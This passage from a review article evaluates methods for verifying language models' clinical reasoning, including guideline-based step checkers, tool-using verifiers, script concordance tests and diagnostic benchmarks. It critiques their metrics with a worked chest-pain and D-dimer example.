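They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results for Qwen3-30B were:

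| Disease | Judge's own estimate, no guideline | Best competing method | GLEAN with active verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.785 | 0.913 | 0.986 |
| Cholecystitis | 0.738 | 0.849 | 0.958 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.751 | 0.859 | 0.906 |

For the first two diseases, the best competing method was answer consistency over 16 runs. For pancreatitis, it was a single judgement of the diagnosis with the guideline in the prompt.

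Much of GLEAN's performance seems to come from the guideline text. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B on all three diseases together, the version with one guideline and no active verification scored 0.857. Replacing the full guideline with a short abstract lowered the score to 0.757, and replacing it with an empty placeholder lowered it to 0.632. Without a guideline, then, the judge's view of whether a step was reasonable was a poor predictor of whether the diagnosis was right.

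GLEAN can also choose between runs. Qwen3-30B reached the right diagnosis 59% of the time with a single run per patient. When GLEAN picked the best of 16 runs, accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 70% when picking by answer consistency.

These results are strong, but a run counted as correct if its final diagnosis matched the patient's, however it got there. The AUROC therefore shows that step ratings, added together, predict a correct diagnosis, but not that a step with a low rating is a bad step. The ratings are also weighted, so a mistake four steps before the end counts for only a sixteenth as much as one in the last step. Zhang and colleagues discount early steps because the agent has little information at that point, which is reasonable for predicting the outcome. But committing to the wrong disease early on may be an agent's most serious mistake.

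Three clinicians also reviewed 50 runs with GLEAN's scores displayed and marked the first wrong step in each. They agreed well with one another on the errors (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) and rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. The kappa doesn't measure how often GLEAN's low scores fell on the steps the clinicians marked.

### A verifier that searches while it reads

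GLEAN chooses its guidelines before it rates the steps, most of them based on the final diagnosis. But a checker may need to read the reasoning before it can select what to look up. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search while checking the reasoning. Their verifier, Med-TIV, reads a medical question and another model's chain of thought. It writes a comment, searches a collection of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, reads the results, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. It then reports whether the chain of thought contains any errors and provides a written critique.

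On the chest-pain rationale, such a verifier could notice the patient's age, search for D-dimer cut-offs in older patients, and find the age-adjusted rule.

The researchers trained Med-TIV by trial and error on chains of thought already labeled correct or incorrect. Each of the two training rounds used 20,000 chains, half of them correct. The verifier made several attempts at each chain and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format. If eight attempts all earned the same reward, the program dropped the chain because the verifier could not learn from it.

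The training data also had labels for individual steps, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately left them out because such labels are expensive and they wanted a method that works without them. The reward therefore never depended on whether the verifier had searched for the right thing or found the right error, even though its critique may name a particular step as wrong. The critique is itself a generated rationale, so a reader has the same reasons to check it.

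The tests used exam-style questions, not patients. For each question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 chains of thought, Med-TIV removed those it judged wrong, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy was 61.0% with a single chain of thought, 66.4% with a plain majority vote, and 75.3% with Med-TIV. An earlier verifier, Med-PRM, which scores each step but retrieves documents only once, reached 70.0%. On the much harder MedXpertQA, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. The abstract describes this gain of about four percentage points as a 32% improvement, which is correct in relative terms.

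Med-TIV added much less when a stronger model wrote the answers. With Qwen2.5-32B, a plain majority vote reached 75.3% on MedQA, and Med-TIV raised that to 76.0%. All the models in this study are now several generations old, so the gain with current models is uncertain and may be small.

Search also contributed less than the design suggests. In a separate comparison, training without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedQA from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%, possibly because exam questions mostly cover established knowledge that the verifier may already have learned in training. Search might help more with recent guideline changes, but the researchers acknowledge that their collection may lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

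Some evidence also suggests that verifiers trained on exam questions do not work as well on real patients' records. In the GLEAN study, Med-PRM's AUROC on hospital records ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, below that of the guideline-based methods. Med-TIV was trained on Med-PRM's training data. It may do better because it can search, but that needs to be tested on real records.

### Computing what the guideline implies

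GLEAN and Med-TIV both use a language model to compare a step with its source. VerClin, presented in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses a logic program for part of this comparison. A language model first converts each guideline into triggers (conditions under which it applies) and exclusions (conditions under which it does not). Triggers can be strong, moderate or weak, and each guideline has a priority from critical to low. The operators ALL, ANY and NOT combine the conditions.

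Another step splits the description of the patient into separate claims. Each claim records who it is about, whether it is affirmed or denied, when it was true, any number and unit, and the exact words it came from. The program can then distinguish the patient's clot from the patient's mother's, or a heart rate on arrival from one taken the next day.

The logic program compares the two sets and gives each condition one of four values. A condition is *entailed* if the claims establish it, *contradicted* if they rule it out, *both* if they conflict, and *unknown* if they do not settle it. For a set of conditions that must all hold, the result is:

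- contradicted, if any condition is contradicted;
- otherwise both, if any condition has conflicting evidence;
- entailed, if every condition is entailed;
- unknown in all other cases.

The last value is useful for incomplete records. Suppose the chest-pain rule requires "no signs of a clot in the leg" and "D-dimer below the cut-off" before a doctor can forgo the scan. The patient's record shows a D-dimer below the cut-off but doesn't mention the legs. Many simple programs treat a missing finding as absent and would return "do not scan". The four-valued system marks the first condition unknown and the second entailed, so the combination is unknown. It therefore doesn't return "do not scan", and a clinician can see that someone has to examine the legs.

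VerClin treats exclusions less cautiously. An entailed exclusion overrides a trigger and a conflicting one leaves the guideline unresolved, but an unknown one has no effect. For example, if a guideline excluded pregnant patients and the record did not mention pregnancy, the guideline would still apply.

Some conditions remain unknown only because the record and the guideline use different words. If such a condition could still change the result, VerClin sends it to a language model, which must cite evidence for its judgement, and then runs the logic again. Next, language models acting as specialists review whether each matching guideline suits the case. If at least one of them accepts a guideline, VerClin passes that guideline to GPT-5.2, which writes the advice.

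The order in which GPT-5.2 receives the guidelines depends on risk as well as fit:

position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

Priority ranks run from 0 for critical to 3 for low, and trigger ranks run from 0 for strong to 2 for weak. A critical guideline with a weak trigger gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A low-priority guideline with a strong trigger gets 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so it comes later. Fan and colleagues illustrate the purpose with an invented case of a 52-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion, a normal first troponin (a blood test for heart damage), a recent 13-hour flight and a sore calf. No single finding is alarming, but the flight and the sore calf weakly trigger guidance on embolism, whose high priority keeps it near the top.

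Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on benchmark cases, not on patients in care. They used two versions of HealthBench, which grades answers to health conversations against written criteria, and part of LLMEval-Med:

| System | HealthBench Hard (1,000 cases) | HealthBench Professional (525) | LLMEval-Med, reasoning and safety (211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
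| GPT-5.2 with five retrieved passages | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2. Most of the gain on HealthBench Professional came from simply giving the model relevant guidance, and the rest of VerClin's procedure added 4.5 points. VerClin will probably help less elsewhere, because its "guidelines" came from the grading criteria of other HealthBench cases, not from medical societies' published documents. The researchers also corrected VerClin's rules using its failures on the same benchmarks they then used to score it, and they describe the results as fitted performance.

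Removing VerClin's components one at a time did not clearly show that its formal parts help. The score on HealthBench Professional fell by 8.7 points without the language model's judgements on unknown conditions, but rose by 0.5 without the module that handles typed clinical meanings. This suggests that the hard part is matching the record's wording to the guideline's, which VerClin still leaves largely to a language model.

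VerClin also does not check GPT-5.2's answer. It only computes which guidelines apply before GPT-5.2 writes the answer. GPT-5.2 could receive the age-adjusted rule and still recommend the scan. An inspector could discover this by comparing the answer with the list of matching guidelines, which VerClin keeps along with the evidence for each match.

### How much of a guideline can run as code

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, compiled guidelines into code on a larger scale and reported how many recommendations they lost at each step. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 US guidelines and related documents. They discarded 827 that lacked a concrete condition and action, and 127 near-duplicates. They turned the remaining 3,796 into decision trees, of which 2,800 passed a check for completeness, clarity and support in the source, and 2,793 became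 working Python functions. About 40% of the distinct candidates therefore never became code, and a language model did much of the checking on the rest.

The researchers used the functions to train a model, MedGuideX, not to check its advice. They generated patient cases, ran the functions to get the recommended action for each, and wrote questions about the results. Some questions were about how the recommendation would change if one fact about the patient were different. Training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Two of the benchmarks come from real hospital records, one from published case reports and one from exam questions. Fine-tuning on the guidelines' text instead lowered the average to 48.5%, so the if-then structure seems to have mattered more than the wording.

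The same functions could be used to check recommendations. With a Wells score of 1.5 and a D-dimer of 580, the chest-pain function returns "do not scan" at age 62 and "scan" at age 45. The recommendation should therefore depend on age, and a rationale that never mentions age deserves a closer look.

Checking is most exact when a guideline is numerical. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) applies three such definitions from intensive care to real patient records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. SOFA scores the failure of six organ systems, SAPS-II estimates the risk of death, and Sepsis-3 defines sepsis partly by a rise in SOFA.

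Their program scores two properties of each step separately. *Derivation correctness* is whether the step follows from the previous one by the rule, and *value correctness* is whether its number matches the real measurements. The chest-pain case shows why both are needed. If a system misreads the D-dimer as 680 and writes "680 is above 620, so scan", the derivation is correct but the value is wrong. The system's actual rationale has a correct value but an incorrect derivation.

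Llama 3.1 70B received the SAPS-II rules and a worked example in its prompt, yet it derived the total score correctly only 32% of the time. The newer Qwen3.6-27B did so 22% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on worked examples was right every time. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the program has to find the numbers in the text, and fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected layout. Even so, a model given the rules may not apply them correctly.

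Staniek and colleagues exclude guidelines that depend on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms. Their criteria would exclude part of the chest-pain rule, because the Wells score includes a judgement about alternative diagnoses.

### Flagging errors in long patient records

A step-level check also needs the patient's record, which may run to hundreds of pages. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts an outcome from such records, writes a rationale with an exact quotation for each reason, and then flags steps that look unreliable. The study used records from real patients to predict death within a year of leaving hospital for patients in MIMIC-IV, and autism and ADHD for children at the researchers' own institution.

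A simple text comparison checks whether each quotation is in the note it cites. To check the reasoning, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to label each step as correct or as one of several types of error, such as an invented finding or an altered number. Because they had no large collection of real errors for training, they used GPT-4o-mini to insert errors into rationales they treated as correct.

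The verifier detected these planted errors very well, with an AUROC of 0.978. Naturally arising errors were much harder to detect. A larger Llama model wrote ten rationales for each of 300 patients, and the verifier ranked them. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning in each rationale followed from its quotations. The lowest-ranked rationales passed 42% of the time, compared with an average of 54% for the other nine. The top-ranked ones passed only 57% of the time, slightly less than those in second place. The verifier could therefore pick out some of the worst rationales but could not reliably identify the best. Li and colleagues call it a preliminary screening tool, and they have no expert labels for individual steps to test it against.

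This gap is a reason to be cautious about any verifier whose reported accuracy was measured on planted errors. A planted error replaces something correct and may leave signs, such as a number that no longer matches the evidence. The chest-pain rationale has no such sign because its quotation would match the laboratory report exactly. A verifier would need information about age-adjusted cut-offs to detect the error.

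### Justified departures

Doctors sometimes have good reason not to follow a guideline. Suppose the 62-year-old's symptoms began three weeks ago. D-dimer can fall in the weeks after a clot forms, so a value just below the cut-off is less reassuring than usual, and a doctor might order the scan anyway. The rule above doesn't mention how long symptoms have lasted. A program that compares the decision with the rule will report the same disagreement whether the doctor had this reason or didn't know about the age-adjusted cut-off.

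Patients can depart from guidelines too. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with diverticulitis who did not meet the guideline's criteria for abdominal tenderness and fever on physical examination. GLEAN's confidence in the diagnosis fell to 0.5 at that step, although the diagnosis was right, and recovered only after the laboratory results and a CT scan. The low rating was a reasonable measure of fit with the guideline, but it would have been unfair as a judgment of the agent's reasoning, because the agent had correctly continued to investigate an unusual case.

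Exceptions known in advance can be written into the rules. VerClin's exclusions work this way, but they cover only what the source text mentions. Staniek and colleagues study exceptions that a hospital might add later, such as a different SOFA score for patients with a particular chronic disease. Their fine-tuned models applied such exceptions almost perfectly to new patients, including some with diagnosis codes that the models had not seen but that belonged to a familiar class. The researchers had no real corrections from clinicians, so they took some exceptions from the literature and made up others. They did not test new kinds of exceptions.

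Many departures from guidelines depend on facts about one patient that no rule covers. A checker could at least separate outputs that leave out a relevant rule from those that mention it and give a reason for departing from it. For example, "The D-dimer is above 500, so scan" leaves out the age-adjusted cut-off, while "The D-dimer is below the age-adjusted cut-off, but the symptoms began three weeks ago, so scan" includes it and gives a reason. A clinician can then check when the symptoms began and whether that justifies scanning this patient. A program may be able to find the date in the record, but the second question needs expert judgement.

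## Were the right diagnostic hypotheses formed and revised?

A system could apply the chest-pain rule correctly, decide against the scan and still miss that the 62-year-old has pneumonia. To catch this kind of error, a checker has to examine which diagnoses are on the differential, what order they are in, and how that order changes as findings arrive.

Medical educators developed ways to grade how students form and revise diagnostic hypotheses, and researchers have since adapted them for language models or built new ones. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the instruments for both students and models in October 2026 and found none that covers everything they count as clinical reasoning.

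### What belongs on the list

The simplest test of a differential is whether it includes the correct diagnosis. A longer list is more likely to include it, so where the diagnosis ranks also matters. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% to 82.5% of runs, depending on its reasoning setting. It ranked that diagnosis first in only 43.9% of runs at the minimal setting and 58.0% at the low setting.

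A good list also includes diagnoses that are unlikely but deadly if missed. For chest pain, these include heart attack, a tear in the aorta, and embolism. The checker has to know whether the system ordered its list by probability or by urgency, because ordering by probability may put these diagnoses near the bottom.

Scoring a differential only against the final diagnosis doesn't test whether it covered the dangerous alternatives. If the patient turns out to have pneumonia, a list with pneumonia alone gets the same credit as one that also includes a heart attack. To test coverage, someone has to write down beforehand which dangerous diagnoses a safe differential for that patient must include.

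### Grading the written reasoning

Revised-IDEA is a ten-point scale for the reasoning that clinicians write in admission notes. It covers a short interpretive summary of the patient's problem, the differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives. According to Jiang and colleagues, its developers reported an intraclass correlation of 0.84 between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for the original IDEA tool was 0.53 to 0.64.

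The chest-pain system's rationale, that the D-dimer exceeds 500 µg/L, would score close to zero. Suppose the system wrote this instead: "A 62-year-old has acute pleuritic pain and a fast heart rate, without leg signs. Embolism and pneumonia are the main possibilities. A collapsed lung is less likely because breath sounds are equal. The D-dimer is above 500, which favours embolism, so the patient needs a scan." This version has all four parts and would score far better, but it makes the same recommendation for the same reason and still doesn't adjust the cut-off for age.

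Revised-IDEA measures how well someone has documented their reasoning, and using it means assuming that the note reflects what the writer thought. That is a reasonable working assumption for a trainee, though it can be wrong. A language model can learn to fill in all four parts for every patient, and only an experiment such as an ablation test could show whether the alternatives it lists affected its answer.

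### Calculating a revision

Bayes's theorem gives an exact standard for revising a probability when the numbers are available. Suppose the clinician puts the probability of embolism at 10% before the D-dimer test, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Then:

pre-test odds = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

post-test odds = 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.0111

post-test probability = 0.0111 / 1.0111 = 1.1%

The probability of embolism falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90, so the probabilities of the other diagnoses should change too. If the patient has exactly one of the listed conditions, the combined probability of the alternatives rises from 90% to 98.9%. A 40% probability of pneumonia, for example, would rise to about 44%, provided that the D-dimer does not favour one alternative over another.

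This calculation counts 580 µg/L as negative. Under the fixed cut-off it is positive, and a likelihood ratio of 2 for a positive result would raise the probability to 18%. A checker therefore has to determine which cut-off applies before judging whether the system revised the probability in the right direction.

The likelihood ratio of 0.1 is also an average over all negative results. A D-dimer of 580 is close to the patient's cut-off of 620, so it is probably weaker evidence against embolism than a D-dimer of 200 would be.

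Clinicians can work out few cases this way. Researchers have not measured likelihood ratios for most of the findings in a typical record, and multiplying the ratios of related findings counts the same evidence twice. For example, the Wells score already includes the heart rate of 104, so a clinician who used that score to estimate the pre-test probability should not count the heart rate again.

### Comparing revisions with an expert panel

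Script concordance testing replaces the calculation with expert judgement. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe how to write the questions. Each one gives a short scenario, a hypothesis and a new finding, and asks how the finding affects the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions individually, and their answers determine the marks:

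credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten clinicians consider embolism in the 62-year-old and then learn that the D-dimer is 580. Six choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

The chest-pain system treated the result as a reason to scan, which corresponds to +1 or +2, so it would get no credit.

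A perfect score on such a test requires always choosing the panel's most popular answer, which few experts do. In this example, the ten panel members' own average credit is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10, or about 0.77. The credits also measure agreement with the panel, not with the evidence. If six of the ten had never heard of the age-adjusted cut-off and chose +1, the chest-pain system would get full marks.

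McCoy and colleagues' preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) presents a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions for testing language models. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the published version compared ten models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. The models scored well below the level they usually reach on multiple-choice exams, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that they often did worse than senior residents. The models came from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, all of which now have newer versions.

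The pattern of errors may be more informative than the scores. The models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. In the example above, a model that answers −2 instead of −1 loses half the credit even though it moved in the right direction, so some of the shortfall could come from how the models use the scale. The comparison with residents is more useful than the one with multiple-choice exams, which is a little unfair because the panel members would not score 100% either.

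### Following a patient through the emergency department

Fournier and colleagues advise against testing one patient's developing case with a chain of questions, because the answers then depend on one another. But diagnosis in practice involves such a chain, and *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests it, using 194 cases from the emergency records of a large academic hospital. For each case, a physician listed three to five possible diagnoses. The model received the findings in stages, rated how each finding changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, and re-ranked the list. Two emergency physicians independently rated the same 787 items, and a third settled their disagreements.

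Mehandru and colleagues compared the ratings using a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A difference of one point on the scale counts as a quarter of a full disagreement, and a reversal from −2 to +2 counts as a full one. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and Microsoft's small model Phi-4 scored 0.54.

The models fell short of physicians on the final ranking of diagnoses. The two physicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.766. The best model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, correlated with the physicians' consensus at 0.634.

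The researchers then gave the models the physicians' written reasons for each rating. Without these reasons, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, had put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases. This rose to 85.6% with the reasons for the current finding, and to 88.1% with the reasons for all earlier findings as well. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' difficulty may lie in revising beliefs, not only in medical knowledge.

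However, some of the reasons reveal part of the answer. One is that embolism does not typically cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". The researchers acknowledge that such reasons may help by directing the model's attention. Seven of the eight models also did worse when they received all the findings at once than when they received them in stages, which counts against the researchers' interpretation. If revision were the main difficulty, the staged version should have been harder.

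The study also shows that internal consistency proves little. Whenever GPT-5.2 rated a diagnosis as more or less likely, it ranked that diagnosis correspondingly higher or lower. Its final rankings still differed from the physicians', so a checker who looked only for contradictions within the output would have found nothing wrong.

### Premature closure

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, argue that language models settle on a diagnosis too early. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from the differential diagnosis to tests, a final diagnosis and management. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all of which now have newer versions.

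The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. This failure rate makes their performance look worse than it was, because an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. For example, a model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. In the study's regression analysis of accuracy, the gap between differential and final-diagnosis questions was about 21 percentage points, which is still large but less dramatic than the failure rate.

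Rao and colleagues conclude that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". That could explain the gap between differential and final-diagnosis performance, but there are other possible explanations. The final-diagnosis question comes after the test results, which should make it easier for anyone, and the study has no physicians for comparison. The failure rate on differential questions also combines closing too early with the opposite mistake, including a diagnosis that does not belong.

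More direct evidence would be a series of differentials from one case that drops a diagnosis before any finding has made it unlikely. ER-Reason comes close because it records the ranking at each stage, but it uses a fixed list of candidates, so no diagnosis can be dropped.

In the chest-pain case, the rationale mentions only embolism. The system may have stopped considering other diagnoses too early (premature closure), or the rationale may just be brief. A checker could ask the system for its full differential, but it may respond with a list that had no influence on the recommendation.

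The study also reports a combined score, PrIME-LLM, which plots a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided figure and measures its area. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the figure, this works out as:

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

Rao and colleagues value the score because it separates the models more than accuracy does. Much of that separation comes from multiplying accuracies. A model with 90% on everything scores 0.81 and a model with 80% scores 0.64, so a gap of 10 points becomes 17. The score ranks the models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

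On this score, models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. ER-Reason found no such advantage. GPT-5.2 Thinking did no better than ordinary GPT-5.2 at revising, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse at ranking with extended thinking than without it. The two results are compatible because Rao and colleagues compared different models, many of the reasoning models were newer, and optional reasoning settings were left off. ER-Reason compared the same models with and without reasoning, which is a better test of whether reasoning at length helps.

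### Changing one finding

A checker can also change one important finding and see whether the diagnosis changes. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, written for this purpose. Each case is a first-person account from a patient or parent. The second case differs from the first in as few details as possible, such as a symptom, a risk factor or the timing, but has a different correct diagnosis.

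The main measure is the "bias trap rate", the share of pairs in which the model fails the changed case after solving the original:

bias trap rate = pairs with only the original right / all pairs with the original right

| Model | Original case right | Bias trap rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |

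All these models are from 2026, but newer versions of GPT and Claude Sonnet are available. The last column shows that testing only the original cases would have made every model look considerably more reliable than it was.

Adewuyi and colleagues call the underlying problem diagnostic fixation, which they define as repeating the original diagnosis when the findings have changed. But the bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case, including a new wrong diagnosis, so it does not measure fixation directly.

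The changed cases may also be harder than the originals. The researchers give full counts for GPT-4o, an older model, with their own retrieval method. It failed 60 of the 167 changed cases whose originals it had solved, and 18 of the 50 whose originals it had missed. Both rates are 36%, so the model was equally likely to fail a changed case whether or not it had solved the original. Fixation could still be present if another effect cancelled it out, such as some topics being difficult in both versions. The researchers would need to count how often the model repeated its first diagnosis to find out.

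Retrieval is also a problem because the two accounts in a pair are so alike that a standard similarity search returns nearly the same documents for both. The researchers' method extracts individual findings from the account, checks whether the retrieved passages cover them, and searches again for any that are not covered. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3%. The method also instructs the model to consider every finding, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the searches alone.

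A differential should change when the findings do, not merely because a colleague holds a mistaken opinion. Lopez and colleagues tested this by showing 21 versions of eight models a clinician's differential that left out the true diagnosis. Fourteen versions became significantly less likely to include that diagnosis. GPT-4o's inclusion rate fell by 29.8 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. When the clinician's list did include the true diagnosis, the inclusion rate rose by an average of 20.4 points, but some of this gain may have come from copying. When a system agrees with the treating doctor, it therefore helps a checker to know whether the system saw the doctor's opinion first.

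### Choosing tests and matching a case report

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, compare models' reasoning with published case reports. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, includes 957 diagnostic cases. GPT-4o extracted the reasoning steps from each report's discussion, and another program checked which of them appeared in a model's answer. The completeness score is the share that appeared. The factuality score is the share of the model's useful steps that agree with medical sources found online.

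With all the test results available, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98.2% for factuality but 83.3% for completeness, so its answers left out about a sixth of the reasoning steps in the reports. Some of those steps may not have been necessary, but this is similar to the problem with omissions in fact checking.

The models did much worse when they had to choose the tests themselves. DeepSeek-R1 identified the right diagnosis in 89.8% of cases when given all the results. When it had one chance to request tests, it asked for only 43.6% of those in the report, and its accuracy fell to 71.8%. Allowing up to five rounds raised accuracy to 76.2%, but the model did not request more of the relevant tests. The models often asked again for results they already had or that were unavailable. The study tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

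The low share of tests requested does not necessarily mean that the choices were poor, because a case report includes only the tests that its patient had. If a model requests another reasonable test, the program counts the request as a mismatch and returns no result. The reports also rarely explain why the doctors ordered each test, so Qiu and colleagues could not score how complete that part of the reasoning was.

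### Comparison with physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 series, mainly o1-preview, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. The tests included 143 complex cases from NEJM conferences, virtual patients and real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the model consistently outperformed physicians.

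Brodeur and colleagues' result on choosing tests looks much better than MedR-Bench's. o1-preview chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases, and physicians judged its plan helpful in another 11%. But people graded these plans and could credit a reasonable alternative, whereas MedR-Bench compared requests with a fixed list.

The comparison on real emergency cases is probably the most relevant to clinical decision support. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's critical letter about the study, reports that the model scored 67% at triage, compared with 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the model helped most when the least information was available, although a non-significant difference does not show that the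 model and the physicians were equally good.

The letter also points out that this was the only head-to-head experiment. The other five compared the model with physicians whose scores came from earlier publications, with different cases and graders, so some of the gap in those experiments may come from the cases or the grading. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Buckley said that models are still far from reproducing everything physicians do, such as examining the patient, and that he wants clinical trials to follow.

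### Why the results differ

The studies asked for different things, which becomes clearer when their results are side by side:

| Study | Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | NEJM cases, virtual patients, emergency cases | Propose diagnoses and plans | Ahead of physicians, most clearly with little information |
| Qiu and colleagues | Published case reports | Choose tests, diagnose and explain | Accurate with all results, weaker when choosing tests |
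| Rao and colleagues | Teaching cases | Answer questions at each stage | Good final diagnoses, poor differentials |
| McCoy and colleagues | Short scenarios | Rate the effect of one finding | Often below senior residents |
| Mehandru and colleagues | Emergency records | Revise a given list repeatedly | Final rankings further from consensus than physicians were from each other |
| Adewuyi and colleagues | Invented patient accounts | Diagnose two similar cases | Many solved cases failed after a small change |

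Differences in results between these studies seem to depend more on the choice of task than on the age of the model. o1-preview was among the oldest models tested and produced the most favourable result, while the much newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did less well on measures that were harder to satisfy. Within a single study, newer models generally do better than older ones, as Rao and colleagues found.

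The favourable results mostly come from asking a model to name a diagnosis from information that someone else has selected. They are less favourable when the model has to choose tests, give a complete list of possible diagnoses or revise its hypotheses by exactly the right amount. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* found a similar contrast when the same models answered two kinds of question in a prenatal diagnosis examination. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, but on questions about patients even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician.

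The tasks also differ in who forms the hypotheses. Script concordance questions and ER-Reason supply the candidate diagnoses, so they test only revision. A system could do well on both and still fail to propose embolism on its own. The NEJM cases and case reports require the model to propose a diagnosis, but a score for the final answer reveals little about how the model revised its list. None of these tests alone covers the full process that Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka described.

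### Which differential should be the standard?

All these scores depend on a reference, and experts often disagree about what it should be. In ER-Reason, the two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues report 54% exact agreement among the physicians who scored differentials from emergency notes in Brodeur and colleagues' study. The tasks differed, but both figures show that one expert's opinion is a weak standard for judging another's.

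Researchers can handle such disagreement by reaching a consensus or by keeping the range of answers. In ER-Reason, a third physician settled each disagreement, so a model could lose marks for giving the same rating as one of the first two physicians. Script concordance scoring instead gives partial credit for minority answers, but it needs more experts. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 experts for important examinations and warn that panels of fewer than ten are less reliable. They also say that very wide disagreement on a question adds only noise and that the best way to score the test is still debated.

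Published cases have a different weakness. Their authors write them after learning the diagnosis, so they tend to include the findings that mattered and omit the many that did not. The chest-pain patient's real record might also contain notes about knee pain, a medication review and a normal scan from three years ago. A case report would probably leave these out, so the model would not have to judge which findings are relevant. The discussion section is also a reconstruction, and may present an orderly path to the diagnosis when the doctors took several wrong turns. MedR-Bench then deducts marks from a model that took a different but reasonable path.

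Real records avoid some of this tidying, but they also reflect their writers' hypotheses. A doctor who never suspected embolism may not have examined the patient's legs or recorded that they looked normal. A differential based on that record may then miss embolism for the same reason.

More than one differential can also be defensible for the same patient. For the 62-year-old, one experienced doctor might put pneumonia first and another a strained chest muscle, and both might reasonably keep embolism on the list until they have the D-dimer result. Marking either doctor wrong because the other's diagnosis turned out to be right would be a mistake. A panel could agree in advance on which diagnoses the list must contain, which orders are acceptable, and which findings should move a diagnosis up or down. The chest-pain system could then put pneumonia or embolism first without losing marks, but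 it would lose marks for leaving out a heart attack or for treating a D-dimer below the patient's cut-off as evidence for embolism.

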